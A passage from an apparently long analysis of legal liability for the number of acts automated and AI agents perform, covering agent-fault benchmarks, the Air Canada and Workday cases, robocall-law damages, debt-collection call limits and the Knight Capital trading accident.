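| The error rate, with that of the best available agent | 75% | 7,500 | $24,375 |

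The same agent making the same mistakes leads to different numbers of claims depending on the benchmark. If the agent is as accurate as a clerk, comparing it with clerks' error rates removes the charge, and the firm is back under negligence. The best available agent is the most demanding benchmark and comes closest to strict liability, but it also departs furthest from the usual meaning of fault. The better agent would prevent only $1.50 of harm at a cost of $2, so the firm is right not to use it, yet the firm would have to pay for not matching it.

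Some of the benchmarks also change as AI use spreads. Ramakrishnan imagines that nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness. The model's error rate is then the profession's, so the model can never do worse than the benchmark, however often it errs. Comparing an agent with the average agent would fail in the same way if every refund firm rented the same one. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, would let AI set the standard for everyone once it is safer than people and a practical substitute for them. That would at least hold clerks and software to the same standard, though clerks might struggle to meet it.

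Often there is no obvious benchmark. Ramakrishnan asks whether a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down should be compared with other models of the same design, models running on the same amount of computing power, or whole systems with their added software. People filed refund claims before agents did, so some claims have a human benchmark, but nobody ever paid a clerk to pursue a $2.50 shipping overcharge. The human benchmark is missing for acts that are worth doing only because software is cheap, and these are the acts most likely to be done too often.

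Another kind of standard looks at how the agent is built instead of using benchmarks. Under the "Reasonable Agent" standard in *Acting with AI*, an agent should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain it is, check at intervals that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can alter without detection. A court can verify these features without much expertise in machine learning. If the log is missing, the court can presume the worst about whoever controlled it. That would help with one of the main problems of judging agents, but a firm whose agent had all four features would pay nothing for the mistakes that remained.

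The confirmation requirement could also limit the number of acts. It covers actions that affect third parties, which on a literal reading includes every refund claim. If someone paid $30 an hour spent a minute confirming each claim, each would cost the firm 50 cents more, and it would file 8,500 a day instead of 9,000. But that money would go to wages rather than to the merchants. Unless the reviewers caught many mistakes, welfare would fall to about $19,100.

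### What courts have decided about automated acts

Courts and legislatures have mostly just stopped companies from treating their software as a separate party. No decision described here goes as far as full vicarious liability, which would mean first finding an AI agent at fault and then making a blameless deployer pay.

The clearest example is AB 316, the California statute that stops defendants from simply blaming the AI system. It doesn't create liability without fault, so a merchant suing the refund firm in negligence would still have to prove everything it had to prove before. *Acting with AI* points out that the statute also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between user and developer. The statute could, however, conflict with the paper's own theory of frolics, because a deployer whose whole defense is that the agent abandoned its task is arguing something very close to what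 the statute forbids.

A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar excuse two years earlier. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the site said they couldn't apply after travelling, and the airline refused the refund. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was just part of the website. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

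The claim in this case was for negligent misrepresentation, and Rivers found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. So this decision, too, only removes an excuse and doesn't make companies automatically liable for their chatbots, as people sometimes suggest when they cite it. In practice it comes rather close to liability without fault, because the airline gave no information about what sort of chatbot it was, and Rivers didn't discuss how the airline had tested it or how often it was wrong. If every misleading answer counts as proof of carelessness, a company pays for all of them, and the total grows with the number of customers who ask. But this was one small claim against a company that offered very little evidence, and a firm with good test records might do better. The duty of care also arose from the relationship between a business and its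 customer, which the merchants don't have with the refund firm.

The largest case in this area concerns job applications. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a company that supplies hiring systems to employers, and that he was rejected every time. He and other applicants allege that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability, among other things. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. According to Epstein Becker Green, the court feared that an artificial distinction between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". ("Agent" here means Workday, the company, and not its software.)

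In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first let applicants over forty join the case as a group. The judge quoted Workday's statement that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software during the period at issue, which began in September 2020. That is more than 600,000 a day. Workday argued that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, and the judge replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason not to tell them about the lawsuit. The group covers only people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, so not all of the 1.1 billion applications count. The judge said that if an employer merely used the software to apply its own criteria, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet.

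Workday has lost most of the main rulings since then. In March 2026 the judge held that the federal law against age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. In June she let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not the employers are liable. The most recent ruling, reported on 6 July in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused Workday permission to appeal immediately on the age claims.

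No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject the proposed class actions. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people, and that applicants reported the same results at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

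*Mobley* goes further than the other two examples because the applicants don't have to prove that Workday was careless or meant to discriminate. They have to identify a hiring practice and show that it caused a significantly worse result for a protected group. If they succeed, Workday could be liable without fault in the ordinary sense. But this wouldn't make a deployer vicariously liable, because Workday supplied the software to the employers that used it and would answer for its own conduct. The legal test also compares the software's results between groups, regardless of how many people it screens. A tool that rejected older and younger applicants at the same rate would pass however many people it turned away.

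## Fixed damages for every act: the American robocall law

The number of automated acts matters much more under the American robocall law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Anyone who receives unlawful automated calls can claim $500 per call without proving any loss, so a company that makes a million such calls can owe $500 million. Congress passed the law in 1991, when Americans were angry about telemarketers calling them at home.

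### Two claims against callers

The main provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, usually called section 227. People who receive unwanted calls can sue under two parts of it.

| | Section 227(b) | Section 227(c)(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical unlawful call | A recorded or artificial voice rings a cellphone without consent | A salesperson rings a number on the national do-not-call registry |
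| Calls needed before someone can sue | One | More than one in twelve months, by or for the same company |
| Damages per violation | $500, or the actual loss if larger | Up to $500, or the actual loss if larger |
| If the caller acted wilfully or knowingly | Up to three times as much | Up to three times as much |
| Defence of reasonable procedures, implemented with due care | No | Yes |

Section 227(b) is a form of strict liability. A caller who believed that everyone on a list had agreed to hear a recording still owes $500 for each person who hadn't. Suppose a company's consent records are wrong for one person in 10,000, and better records wouldn't be worth their cost. If everyone it called without consent sued, the company would pay an average of 5 cents per call, so it would stop making calls that were worth less than 5 cents to it.

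Section 227(c)(5) is closer to negligence, except that the caller has to prove its own care. Suppose a company carefully removes registered numbers from its lists but still misses one in 10,000. It owes nothing for those mistakes whether it makes a million calls or a billion, so liability again doesn't control the number of calls.

The two-call requirement doesn't limit the total number of calls a company makes either. A company could call ten million registered numbers once each, and none of the people it called could sue under section 227(c)(5), although federal agencies and state attorneys general could still act.

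### Why a 50-cent nuisance might cost $500

Suppose an unwanted call does 50 cents of harm by wasting someone's time. Damages of 50 cents would be useless, because hardly anyone would sue for them. Write h for the harm, p for the chance that the caller ends up paying for a given unlawful call, and D for the damages. The caller expects to pay p × D per call, which equals the harm if

D = h/p.

If callers pay for one unlawful call in a thousand, the right sum is $0.50/0.001 = $500. A caller then makes a call only if it is worth more than 50 cents to the caller, exactly as if every recipient collected 50 cents. (The harm and the chance are invented, and nothing in the Act shows that Congress chose $500 this way.)

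The right sum depends heavily on p.

| Chance of paying for a call | Right sum for 50 cents of harm | What a caller expects to pay per call at $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | Half a cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 50 cents |
| 1 in 50 | $25 | $10 |
| Certain | 50 cents | $500 |

A single fixed sum can't suit every caller. A pharmacy chain with good phone records might pay for one unlawful call in 50, and would then be far too cautious about reminding people to collect their prescriptions. A fraudster who calls from abroad and hides the number might pay for only one in 100,000, so the law would barely deter them.

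The sum also affects p, because people are much more likely to sue for $500 than for 50 cents. Class actions raise p further, and they can combine many payments into one. If one call in a thousand leads to a payment, a company that makes a million calls might pay 1,000 people $500 each, or it might face a one-in-a-thousand chance of a class action that makes it pay for all million calls at once. The company would owe $500,000 on average either way, but few companies could pay $500 million, so the threat of the class action deters them less.

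Tripling the damages makes the law harsher than the formula requires. A company that treated $500 as a fee and deliberately called people without consent would be acting knowingly, so it could owe $1,500 a call. That makes more sense if Congress wanted to stop these calls altogether than if it only wanted callers to take the harm into account.

### Dish Network's 51,119 calls

Thomas Krakauer put his number on the do-not-call registry in 2003. In 2009 Satellite Systems Network began calling him to sell Dish Network's satellite television, and it kept calling after he complained to Dish. He sued Dish under section 227(c)(5) on behalf of everyone in a similar position.

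The jury awarded $400 for each of 51,119 calls, about $20.4 million, according to Manatt's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $61M Award Against Dish*. The trial judge found that Dish had acted wilfully and tripled the award to more than $61 million, or $1,200 a call. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the full award. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bailey Glasser's *Krakauer v. Dish Network LLC*, a page by the firm that represented the class).

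In the appeals court's opinion in *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C.*, Wilkinson (2019) explained that Congress wanted to deter calls that annoy many people but give few of them a reason to sue. Fixed damages made it practical to combine the claims of 18,066 people, because nobody had to prove a loss. If they had, the court would have had to consider, for each person, "how irritated it felt when the phone rang". The phone records showed when each call took place and whether it connected.

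Dish hadn't made any of the calls, and it pointed to a contract that treated Satellite Systems Network as a separate business. But people can sue over calls made "by or on behalf of" a company, and the court looked at how the two companies worked in practice. Dish had broad control over Satellite Systems Network's technology and records, let it use Dish's name, knew that the marketer was breaking the law and profited from its calls. In 2009 Dish had also promised 46 state attorneys general that it would make its marketers comply, but it did nothing to monitor Satellite Systems Network. Dish occasionally told the company to obey the law, but those instructions didn't protect Dish from liability.

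### ViSalus's 1.85 million calls

ViSalus sold weight-loss products through a network of customers and promoters. When people left, it called them to win them back, and by 2015 it had a system that could make tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button. Lori Wakefield, who had left in 2013, received five recorded messages in April 2015 and brought a class action under section 227(b). In 2019 a jury found that ViSalus had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls. At $500 per call, the damages came to $925,220,000.

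The main problem with the calls was that ViSalus lacked the required written consent. People had given ViSalus their phone numbers when they joined, but since October 2013 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which implements the Act, had required their written agreement to recorded sales calls. Two months after the verdict, the FCC retroactively excused ViSalus from this rule, as it had excused nine other companies. The waiver came too late to help, because ViSalus had chosen not to argue at trial that people had consented.

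ViSalus then argued that such a large total was unconstitutional and asked the trial judge to cut the damages to at most $1 a call. Simon (2020) refused in *Opinion and Order*. BehindMLM's *What happened to Visalus?* quotes his objection that a cut would "effectively immunize illegal conduct" once a company had broken the law often enough. JD Supra pointed out that this ruling conflicted with a recent decision by another appeals court, which had approved cutting an award of $1.6 billion to about $32 million, or $10 a call.

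The appeals court sent the question back to Simon. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc*, Tallman (2022) applied a test from a 1919 Supreme Court case about a railway that overcharged passengers. Under that test, a penalty fixed by statute is unconstitutional only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". Tallman held that total damages can fail the test even when $500 for one call is acceptable, but only very rarely. A judge has to compare the total with the conduct and with the statute's aims of compensation, deterrence and punishment. Tallman noted that Congress could have capped the total, as it did for class actions against debt collectors, but chose not to.

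Under the 1919 test, courts also consider the "numberless opportunities for committing the offense". This favours large penalties for automated acts, because software gives a company more opportunities than ticket clerks gave a railway.

In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to review the case. In February 2024 Simon postponed the constitutional question until class members had claimed their money. He thought the total would probably be acceptable if 15% or fewer did so, and said he might return some or all of the unclaimed money to ViSalus. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, calculates that 15% would be $139 million and complains that Simon never explained why that sum would be constitutional. No final figure seems to have been published since.

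Tallman's test now applies beyond robocalls. In August 2024 the same appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider a decision to cut a $91 million claim for statutory damages to $8.3 million, because the judge had used the stricter test for punitive damages (Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (2024)).

When a court reduces the total damages, the way it does so affects the number of calls more than the fact that it does. If courts capped the total at $50 million, a company would reach the cap after 100,000 unlawful calls and pay nothing for another 1.9 million. If courts instead cut the damages to $10 a call, two million calls would cost the company $20 million, and each further call would still cost $10. Simon's objection is therefore very strong against a cap on the total, but weaker against a lower sum per call.

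### The effect on the number of calls

YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received nearly 60 billion robocalls in 2019 and still more than 50 billion in 2024. These figures include lawful calls, such as appointment reminders, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the Act. Tallman notes that in 2020, nearly thirty years after the Act passed, the Supreme Court called the number of complaints to the government "staggering".

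The formula helps explain why. Suppose each robocall earns a fraudster one cent more than it costs to make. Damages of $500 will stop the calls only if the fraudster expects to pay damages on at least one in 50,000. The Act covers calls to the United States from abroad, but a recipient who sees only a false number doesn't know whom to sue, and may be unable to collect a judgment from a foreign caller. Insolvency also weakens the law, because a company with $1 million can pay damages on only 2,000 calls.

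Dish and ViSalus were identifiable American companies with phone records. The law probably affects companies like these most, while much of the nuisance comes from callers it can't reach. So the high volume of calls is poor evidence that fixed damages don't deter companies that expect to pay them. It does show that fixed damages need to be combined with ways to trace or block the callers the law can't reach.

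### Excessive awards and professional plaintiffs

Lawyers who defend companies complain that the law punishes honest mistakes too heavily. Foley & Lardner's *Recent Decision from District of Oregon Denying Enhanced Damages Underscores Vast Liability* cites awards and settlements of tens of millions of dollars or more, even for accidental violations. Klotz adds that the threat of a huge award puts great pressure on companies to settle, even if they did little harm.

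Critics can point to ViSalus, which faced a bill of nearly $1 billion for calls that the FCC later excused. Defenders usually reply that small damages would not deter most callers. Under the formula, both sides can be right, because the same sum is too high for a company that is almost certain to be caught and too low for one that almost never is.

Settlements are also much smaller than the headline awards. TCPAWorld's *VISION?* (2025) reports that VisionWorks, a chain of opticians, agreed to pay $2.6 million over marketing texts sent to people who had asked it to stop. That was about $32 for each of 83,000 people, or $16 a text if each person received two unlawful texts. Kaiser paid about $143 per person in a similar case. The writer, a defence lawyer, thought Kaiser's settlement might be the worst ever under the Act.

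Other critics object to professional plaintiffs, who make a business of collecting unlawful calls. In 2016 a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected a lawsuit by a woman who had bought at least 35 cellphones to sue over the calls they received. This seems right, because a call to a phone that someone keeps only for lawsuits does no harm. But a person who gets unwanted calls on an ordinary phone and sues over every one helps enforce the law. If many people did this, the better response would be to lower the sum per call, since p would have risen.

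Judges can also refuse to let an unsuitable person represent a class. In a 2026 case over recorded medical appointment reminders, a Maryland judge refused to let a plaintiff represent a proposed class of thousands, partly because he had thrown his phone into the Mississippi River (Law360's *Geico Call Class Sunk After Plaintiff Tosses Phone In River*). Such refusals are another reason companies often don't pay for their calls.

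### AI voices

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act. A company whose AI agent calls someone's cellphone without consent can therefore owe $500 even if the agent holds a natural conversation and never plays a recording.

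Courts no longer have to follow that ruling. In *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes, the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial judges can interpret the Act for themselves in private lawsuits, though they should give the FCC's view due respect. A judge could decide that an AI agent's voice isn't artificial, but that would be an odd reading of the word.

A caller also doesn't need to use an automatic dialler to be liable for an artificial voice. In a May 2026 New Jersey case reported by National Law Review, the defendant argued that the claim failed because no dialler was involved. The court's ruling suggests that the voice can be enough, as the wording of section 227(b) also implies. This matters for AI agents because one that rings customers from a list probably isn't an automatic dialler, which the Act defines as equipment that can generate random or sequential numbers.

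No 2026 decision seems to have settled how the Act applies to an AI caller. The closest case is a proposed class action in Texas alleging that three law firms used AI-generated calls to find clients (Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*), which is so far unproven.

The FCC could also loosen the rules itself. In 2026 Club for Growth, a political advocacy group, asked it to let political callers ring cellphones with recorded or AI voices without prior consent, as long as they stayed within limits on the number of calls and let people opt out. The request was still pending in October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Rouzer expected the change to bring more unwanted calls and fake voices of well-known people (*Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, National Consumer Law Center, 2026). The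 change would replace damages for every unconsented call with a limit on the number of such calls, so callers within the limit would pay nothing.

### Text messages

Most AI agents write more than they speak, and the law on written messages is much less settled.

- In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that texts are calls under the Act. But it also held that sending a video with a recorded voice, which the recipient has to play, isn't a call using a recorded voice (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026)).
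- In February a judge in Georgia dismissed do-not-call claims over marketing texts from 1800Flowers. Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims* describes a growing split among trial judges since *McLaughlin*.
- In June a judge in Texas dismissed a claim over two "pre-recorded text messages" because section 227(b)'s ban on artificial and recorded voices didn't cover them (TCPAWorld's *CASE DISMISSED* (2026)). The plaintiff had no lawyer and didn't respond to the motion, so the decision may carry little weight.
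- In July the Seventh Circuit held that the do-not-call restrictions don't cover texts (Law360's *7th Circ. Says TCPA Do-Not-Call Rule Doesn't Cover Texts*).

A September ruling in Florida could narrow the do-not-call claims much further. The judge decided that cellphone users can't bring these claims because they aren't "residential" subscribers. Maatman, Riley and Garippo, in *Florida Federal Court Holds That The TCPA's Do-Not-Call Provisions Do Not Apply*, think the ruling could transform such lawsuits nationwide if other courts agree.

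An agent could easily use these gaps. The firm could owe $500,000 a day if the refund agent called 1,000 merchants' cellphones a day with an artificial voice and without their consent, but it would owe nothing under the Act if the agent emailed the same demands. A rule meant to control the number of an agent's messages should therefore cover unwanted messages however the agent sends them.

### Fixed damages for messages, claims and orders

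Fixed damages would suit advertising messages best. A message is unlawful if the recipient hasn't agreed to it, and a court can often check this from the deployer's records. Recipients also don't have to prove how much a few wasted seconds harmed them. If the rule is meant to control volume, it should not include the due-care defence.

Refund claims need a different test, since a customer's right to a refund can't depend on the merchant's consent. A statute could instead set fixed damages for each wrong claim. As shown earlier, if the firm expects to pay only a tenth of the $50 it owes for each wrong claim, it stops checking its claims and files far too many. Damages of $50/0.1 = $500 would solve this. The firm would then expect to pay $2 for each checked claim and $5 for each unchecked one, so it would check its claims and file 7,000, the best number.

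But the sum has to change if more merchants collect.

| Share of wrong claims the firm pays for | Claims a day at $500 per wrong claim | Welfare a day | Right sum per wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 7,000 | $24,500 | $500 |
| A quarter | 4,000 | $20,000 | $200 |
| All | 0 | $0 | $50 |

If the firm paid $500 for every wrong claim, even a checked claim would cost it $21 on average. That is more than any claim is worth, so the firm would shut down. A firm using agents could easily end up paying for every wrong claim, because a marketplace could use the agents' logs to credit merchants automatically. Copying the robocall law's $500 would then be a serious mistake. Where software makes harmful acts easy to trace, the fixed sum should be close to the actual harm.

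Orders often need no statute. Suppose a shopping agent books tables at ten restaurants and cancels nine of them. The restaurants deal with the customer directly, so they can charge a cancellation fee and set it themselves. Fixed damages would be more useful when an agent places fake orders or books under false names, since the restaurants can't easily collect a fee from someone they can't identify. (The same difficulty would make the damages hard to collect, too.)

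Fixed damages are also unnecessary when losses are large. A California law signed in September 2026 as part of a package to protect children lets people sue AI chatbot operators for actual damages and attorneys' fees (Gonzalez, 2026, *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR*). The family of a seriously injured child has good reason to sue for actual damages, but someone who loses 50 cents doesn't, even if the defendant pays the attorneys' fees.

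Extra damages for knowing violations would also work well for AI agents. If a merchant told the refund firm that its agent was confusing days and months, and the firm kept filing the same wrong claims, tripling the damages would give the firm a strong reason to stop.

The rule that made Dish liable would need rewording for AI agents. Making companies pay for acts done on their behalf would stop a deployer from avoiding the damages by handing its agent to a contractor. But the refund firm files claims on behalf of its customers, so the same wording could make a customer owe $500 for a mistake that only the firm could have prevented. A statute should instead make liable whoever controls the agent and profits from the volume of its acts.

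## Legal limits on the number of acts: debt collection and automated trading

The robocall law makes companies pay for each unlawful call, but it doesn't limit how many calls they can make. Some other laws do set a limit, or make companies choose one in advance, so courts don't have to decide how many acts are too many. The best examples come from debt collection and stock trading.

### Seven calls in seven days

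Congress passed the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act in 1977, mainly to control companies that collect debts for others. Section 806(5) forbids them to call people "repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass." It sets no limit on the number of calls, so courts had to judge each pattern of calls, and they disagreed. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Holds 79 Calls in 22 Month Span Is Not Harassing* (2019) describes a case that the collector won. Another federal judge thought a jury could find harassment in 77 calls over 73 days, sometimes five in a day, that continued after the woman asked the collector to stop. An opinion on the website of the law firm Severson & Werson mentions a court that required a trial to decide whether 26 or 28 calls in two months showed an intent to harass.

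The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, added numerical limits on debt collectors' calls in Regulation F, which took effect in November 2021. Under *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a court presumes a violation if a collector calls someone about a particular debt more than seven times in seven days, or calls again within seven days of speaking to the person about it. If the collector stays within both limits, the court presumes that it complied.

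Suppose a debt collector calls someone about a mortgage eight times in seven days. The borrower can prove this with phone records alone, and the collector then has to prove that it didn't mean to harass anyone. It might show that mortgage rules required the last call. But it can't justify a call by saying that a discount was about to expire if it could have extended the discount.

If the collector makes only seven calls, the borrower has to prove intent to harass, perhaps by showing that six of them came on the same day. Proving intent can be hard. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Texas Federal District Court Grants Summary Judgment on FDCPA and TDCA Claims* (2025) describes a woman who received six texts and calls meant for someone else, including calls after she had replied "STOP". The judge relied on earlier cases with similar numbers of contacts and rejected her harassment claim.

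The CFPB originally proposed a fixed limit. Consumer advocates objected that this would protect a collector that made the maximum 49 calls a week about seven debts purely to harass someone. Some collectors objected that the Act requires intent, which a count of calls can't establish. The presumption partly addresses both objections, because either side can try to show that the number of calls is misleading.

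### Why seven?

The CFPB presented the limit of seven calls as a balance between sparing people constant calls and giving collectors a fair chance to reach them. Its announcement, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule*, mentions more than 14,000 comments on the proposed rule. When the CFPB published the rule in November 2020, it reported that over a thousand commenters wanted a limit of two attempted calls a week per person. One local government had for decades allowed only two contacts a week about a debt. But one collector said it needed 50 to 75 calls to reach a single person.

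A commenter who wanted fewer calls cited a Treasury pilot programme in which borrowers answered less than 2% of calls. But low answer rates also help explain why collectors want to make more calls. If each call has a 2% chance of being answered, a collector has a 13% chance of reaching someone with seven calls and a 64% chance with fifty.

These arguments could support almost any number from two to fifty. A judge would struggle to explain why seven calls were reasonable and eight were not, but an agency can choose a sensible figure and tell every collector in advance.

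The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020), an online version of the federal code. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) lists no plan to change the call limits, though the CFPB is reconsidering which debt collectors it supervises. Enforcement has probably weakened, though. RMAI's *Trump Shifts CFPB Pick to Treasury*, a notice from a trade association, reports that the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, including some on Regulation F. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) reports that it abandoned nearly twenty lawsuits and other actions begun under its previous leadership. Private lawsuits are therefore likely to matter more.

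### What the call limit leaves uncontrolled

Because the limit applies to each debt, a collector can call someone with three debts 21 times a week and still be presumed to have complied. A collector with a million debts can make seven million calls a week. The rule therefore limits how often a collector calls a person about one debt, but not how many calls it makes in total.

A per-person limit on calls would make sense if repeated calls to the same person do more harm than the same number of calls to different people. A member of the Federal Trade Commission made roughly this argument in a comment on the rule. The person learns less from each further call, but the call may be worth more to the collector because stress pushes people to pay. This argument doesn't support a separate limit for each debt, since 21 calls are probably just as stressful whether they concern three debts or one.

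The rule also sets no number for texts and emails. State attorneys general and others predicted that collectors would rely on them heavily, and some commenters pointed out that they cost almost nothing to send. The CFPB doubted that sending excessive messages would generally be profitable, and said that many unsolicited texts a day for several days would probably break the Act's general ban on harassment. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Evaluating Regulation F* (2022), consumer advocates reported that most collectors seemed to respect the call limits. Many of the advocates had also noticed collectors sending texts and emails more often. The call limits may have caused some of this increase, but so may the rule's clarification of how collectors could use electronic messages. An AI agent that writes to debtors would be subject to the ban on harassment but not to a fixed limit on the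 number of messages.

Damages give large collectors only a weak reason to make fewer unlawful calls. Someone who sues alone can recover any actual loss plus up to $1,000, a limit that courts generally apply to the whole lawsuit rather than to each call. In a class action, Congress limited the total additional damages for everyone except the named plaintiffs to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less.

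For a collector worth $10 million, the limit is $100,000. That is $100 per person if it calls 1,000 people too often, and $1 per person if it calls 100,000. Calling another 100,000 people too often adds no liability beyond any actual losses they can prove. At the robocall law's $500 a call, even one unlawful call to each of 100,000 people would cost $50 million.

### Limits on automated orders

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted the Market Access Rule. It requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to have controls that stop orders once a customer, or the broker itself, passes a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders of the wrong price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

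The SEC left each broker to choose suitable thresholds. This avoids having to find one number for every business, but it mainly prevents accidents. Under a similar rule for refund agents, the refund firm might set a limit of 20,000 claims a day, which would stop an agent that had run out of control. The firm would have no reason to choose 7,000 unless it also had to pay for the merchants' losses.

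European rules that took effect in 2018 come closer to limiting the number of orders. They required exchanges to cap how many orders each member could send per second, and to cap each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. A firm that sends 1,000 orders and makes ten trades has a ratio of 99, because the formula divides orders by trades and subtracts one. Firms that trade by algorithm also had to limit how many messages they sent. After a set number of repeated executions, their software had to switch off a trading strategy until a designated employee turned it back on.

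A cap on a ratio doesn't cap the total, since a firm that trades ten times as much can send ten times as many orders. If a regulator allowed refund firms one wrong claim for every 24 right ones, the cap would control the accuracy of claims but not their number, and the refund firm would comply whether it made 7,000, 9,000 or 90,000 claims a day.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital had position limits on 1 August 2012, but nothing that automatically enforced them across the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what happened. (Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.)

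Knight used a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, and didn't retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server turned Power Peg back on. It kept sending orders without detecting that it had already filled the original ones.

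Knight made four million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, in response to 212 customer orders. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short, and lost more than $460 million closing them.

Knight could have stopped this in several ways. Its system had sent staff 97 emails about Power Peg before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff later removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made the problem worse. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but reaching it didn't stop the orders. If most of the positions built up there at a steady rate, an automatic stop at that limit would have halted trading after a second or two.

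Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost. The case was the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC's announcement of the settlement (SEC, 2013).

In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some traders got worse prices and others got better ones, so much of Knight's loss was probably somebody else's gain. Knight therefore stood to lose more than the harm it did to others, but it still hadn't arranged for a second technician to check the servers.

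This is a problem for the economic case for strict liability, which assumes that firms will take worthwhile precautions if they bear the losses. Knight seems to have badly underestimated the risk. In October 2011 it accidentally used test data in live trading, lost nearly $7.5 million, and responded by fixing that particular problem. Greater liability to other traders would probably not have made Knight notice the danger.

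The Market Access Rule didn't prevent the accident either, although it had been in force for more than a year. But an inspector can check in advance whether a firm has an automatic stop, whereas a liability rule depends on the firm foreseeing the accident. A charge per order wouldn't have helped, because nobody at Knight decided to send the extra orders.

### When a limit works better than a charge

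When a firm does decide how often to act, a regulator could either charge it for each act or limit the number. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a regulator who knows everything can reach the same result either way. The choice matters when the regulator doesn't know what the acts are worth to the firm. If the regulator sets the wrong charge, the firm will act too often or too rarely. A limit makes the number of acts more predictable, but it may block valuable acts or leave room for worthless ones.

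Write k for how quickly the value of further acts falls and m for how quickly the harm from each further act rises. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value of acts, a charge is better than a fixed number by

σ²(k − m)/2k².

A charge is therefore better than a fixed number if k is larger than m, and worse if k is smaller. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Mideksa and Weitzman, 2019) gives the same test for pollution control. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula because it causes the same expected loss under either rule, as *Price vs Quantity* (Bourany, 2023) points out.

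Each of the refund firm's claims does $2 of expected harm after the $1 check, so m is zero and a charge should be the better rule. Suppose the first claim is worth $12 to the firm on busy days and $8 on quiet days. Busy and quiet days are equally common, and the regulator can't tell them apart.

| Rule | Claims on a busy day | Claims on a quiet day | Average welfare lost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
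| Charge of $2 a claim | 9,000 | 5,000 | $0 |
| Limit of 9,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 | $1,000 |
| Limit of 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | $2,000 |
| Neither | 11,000 | 7,000 | $2,000 |

A limit of 7,000, the right number for an average day, is no better than no limit. It blocks 2,000 worthwhile claims on busy days and has no effect on quiet ones. Even the best limit loses an average of $1,000 a day compared with a charge.

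A flood of trading orders is different. Suppose an exchange can handle 10,000 orders a minute without trouble, but each order beyond that does 20 cents of harm by delaying other people's orders. The first order is worth 3 cents to traders on busy days and 2 cents on quiet days, and the value of each later order falls by only a tenth of a cent per thousand orders.

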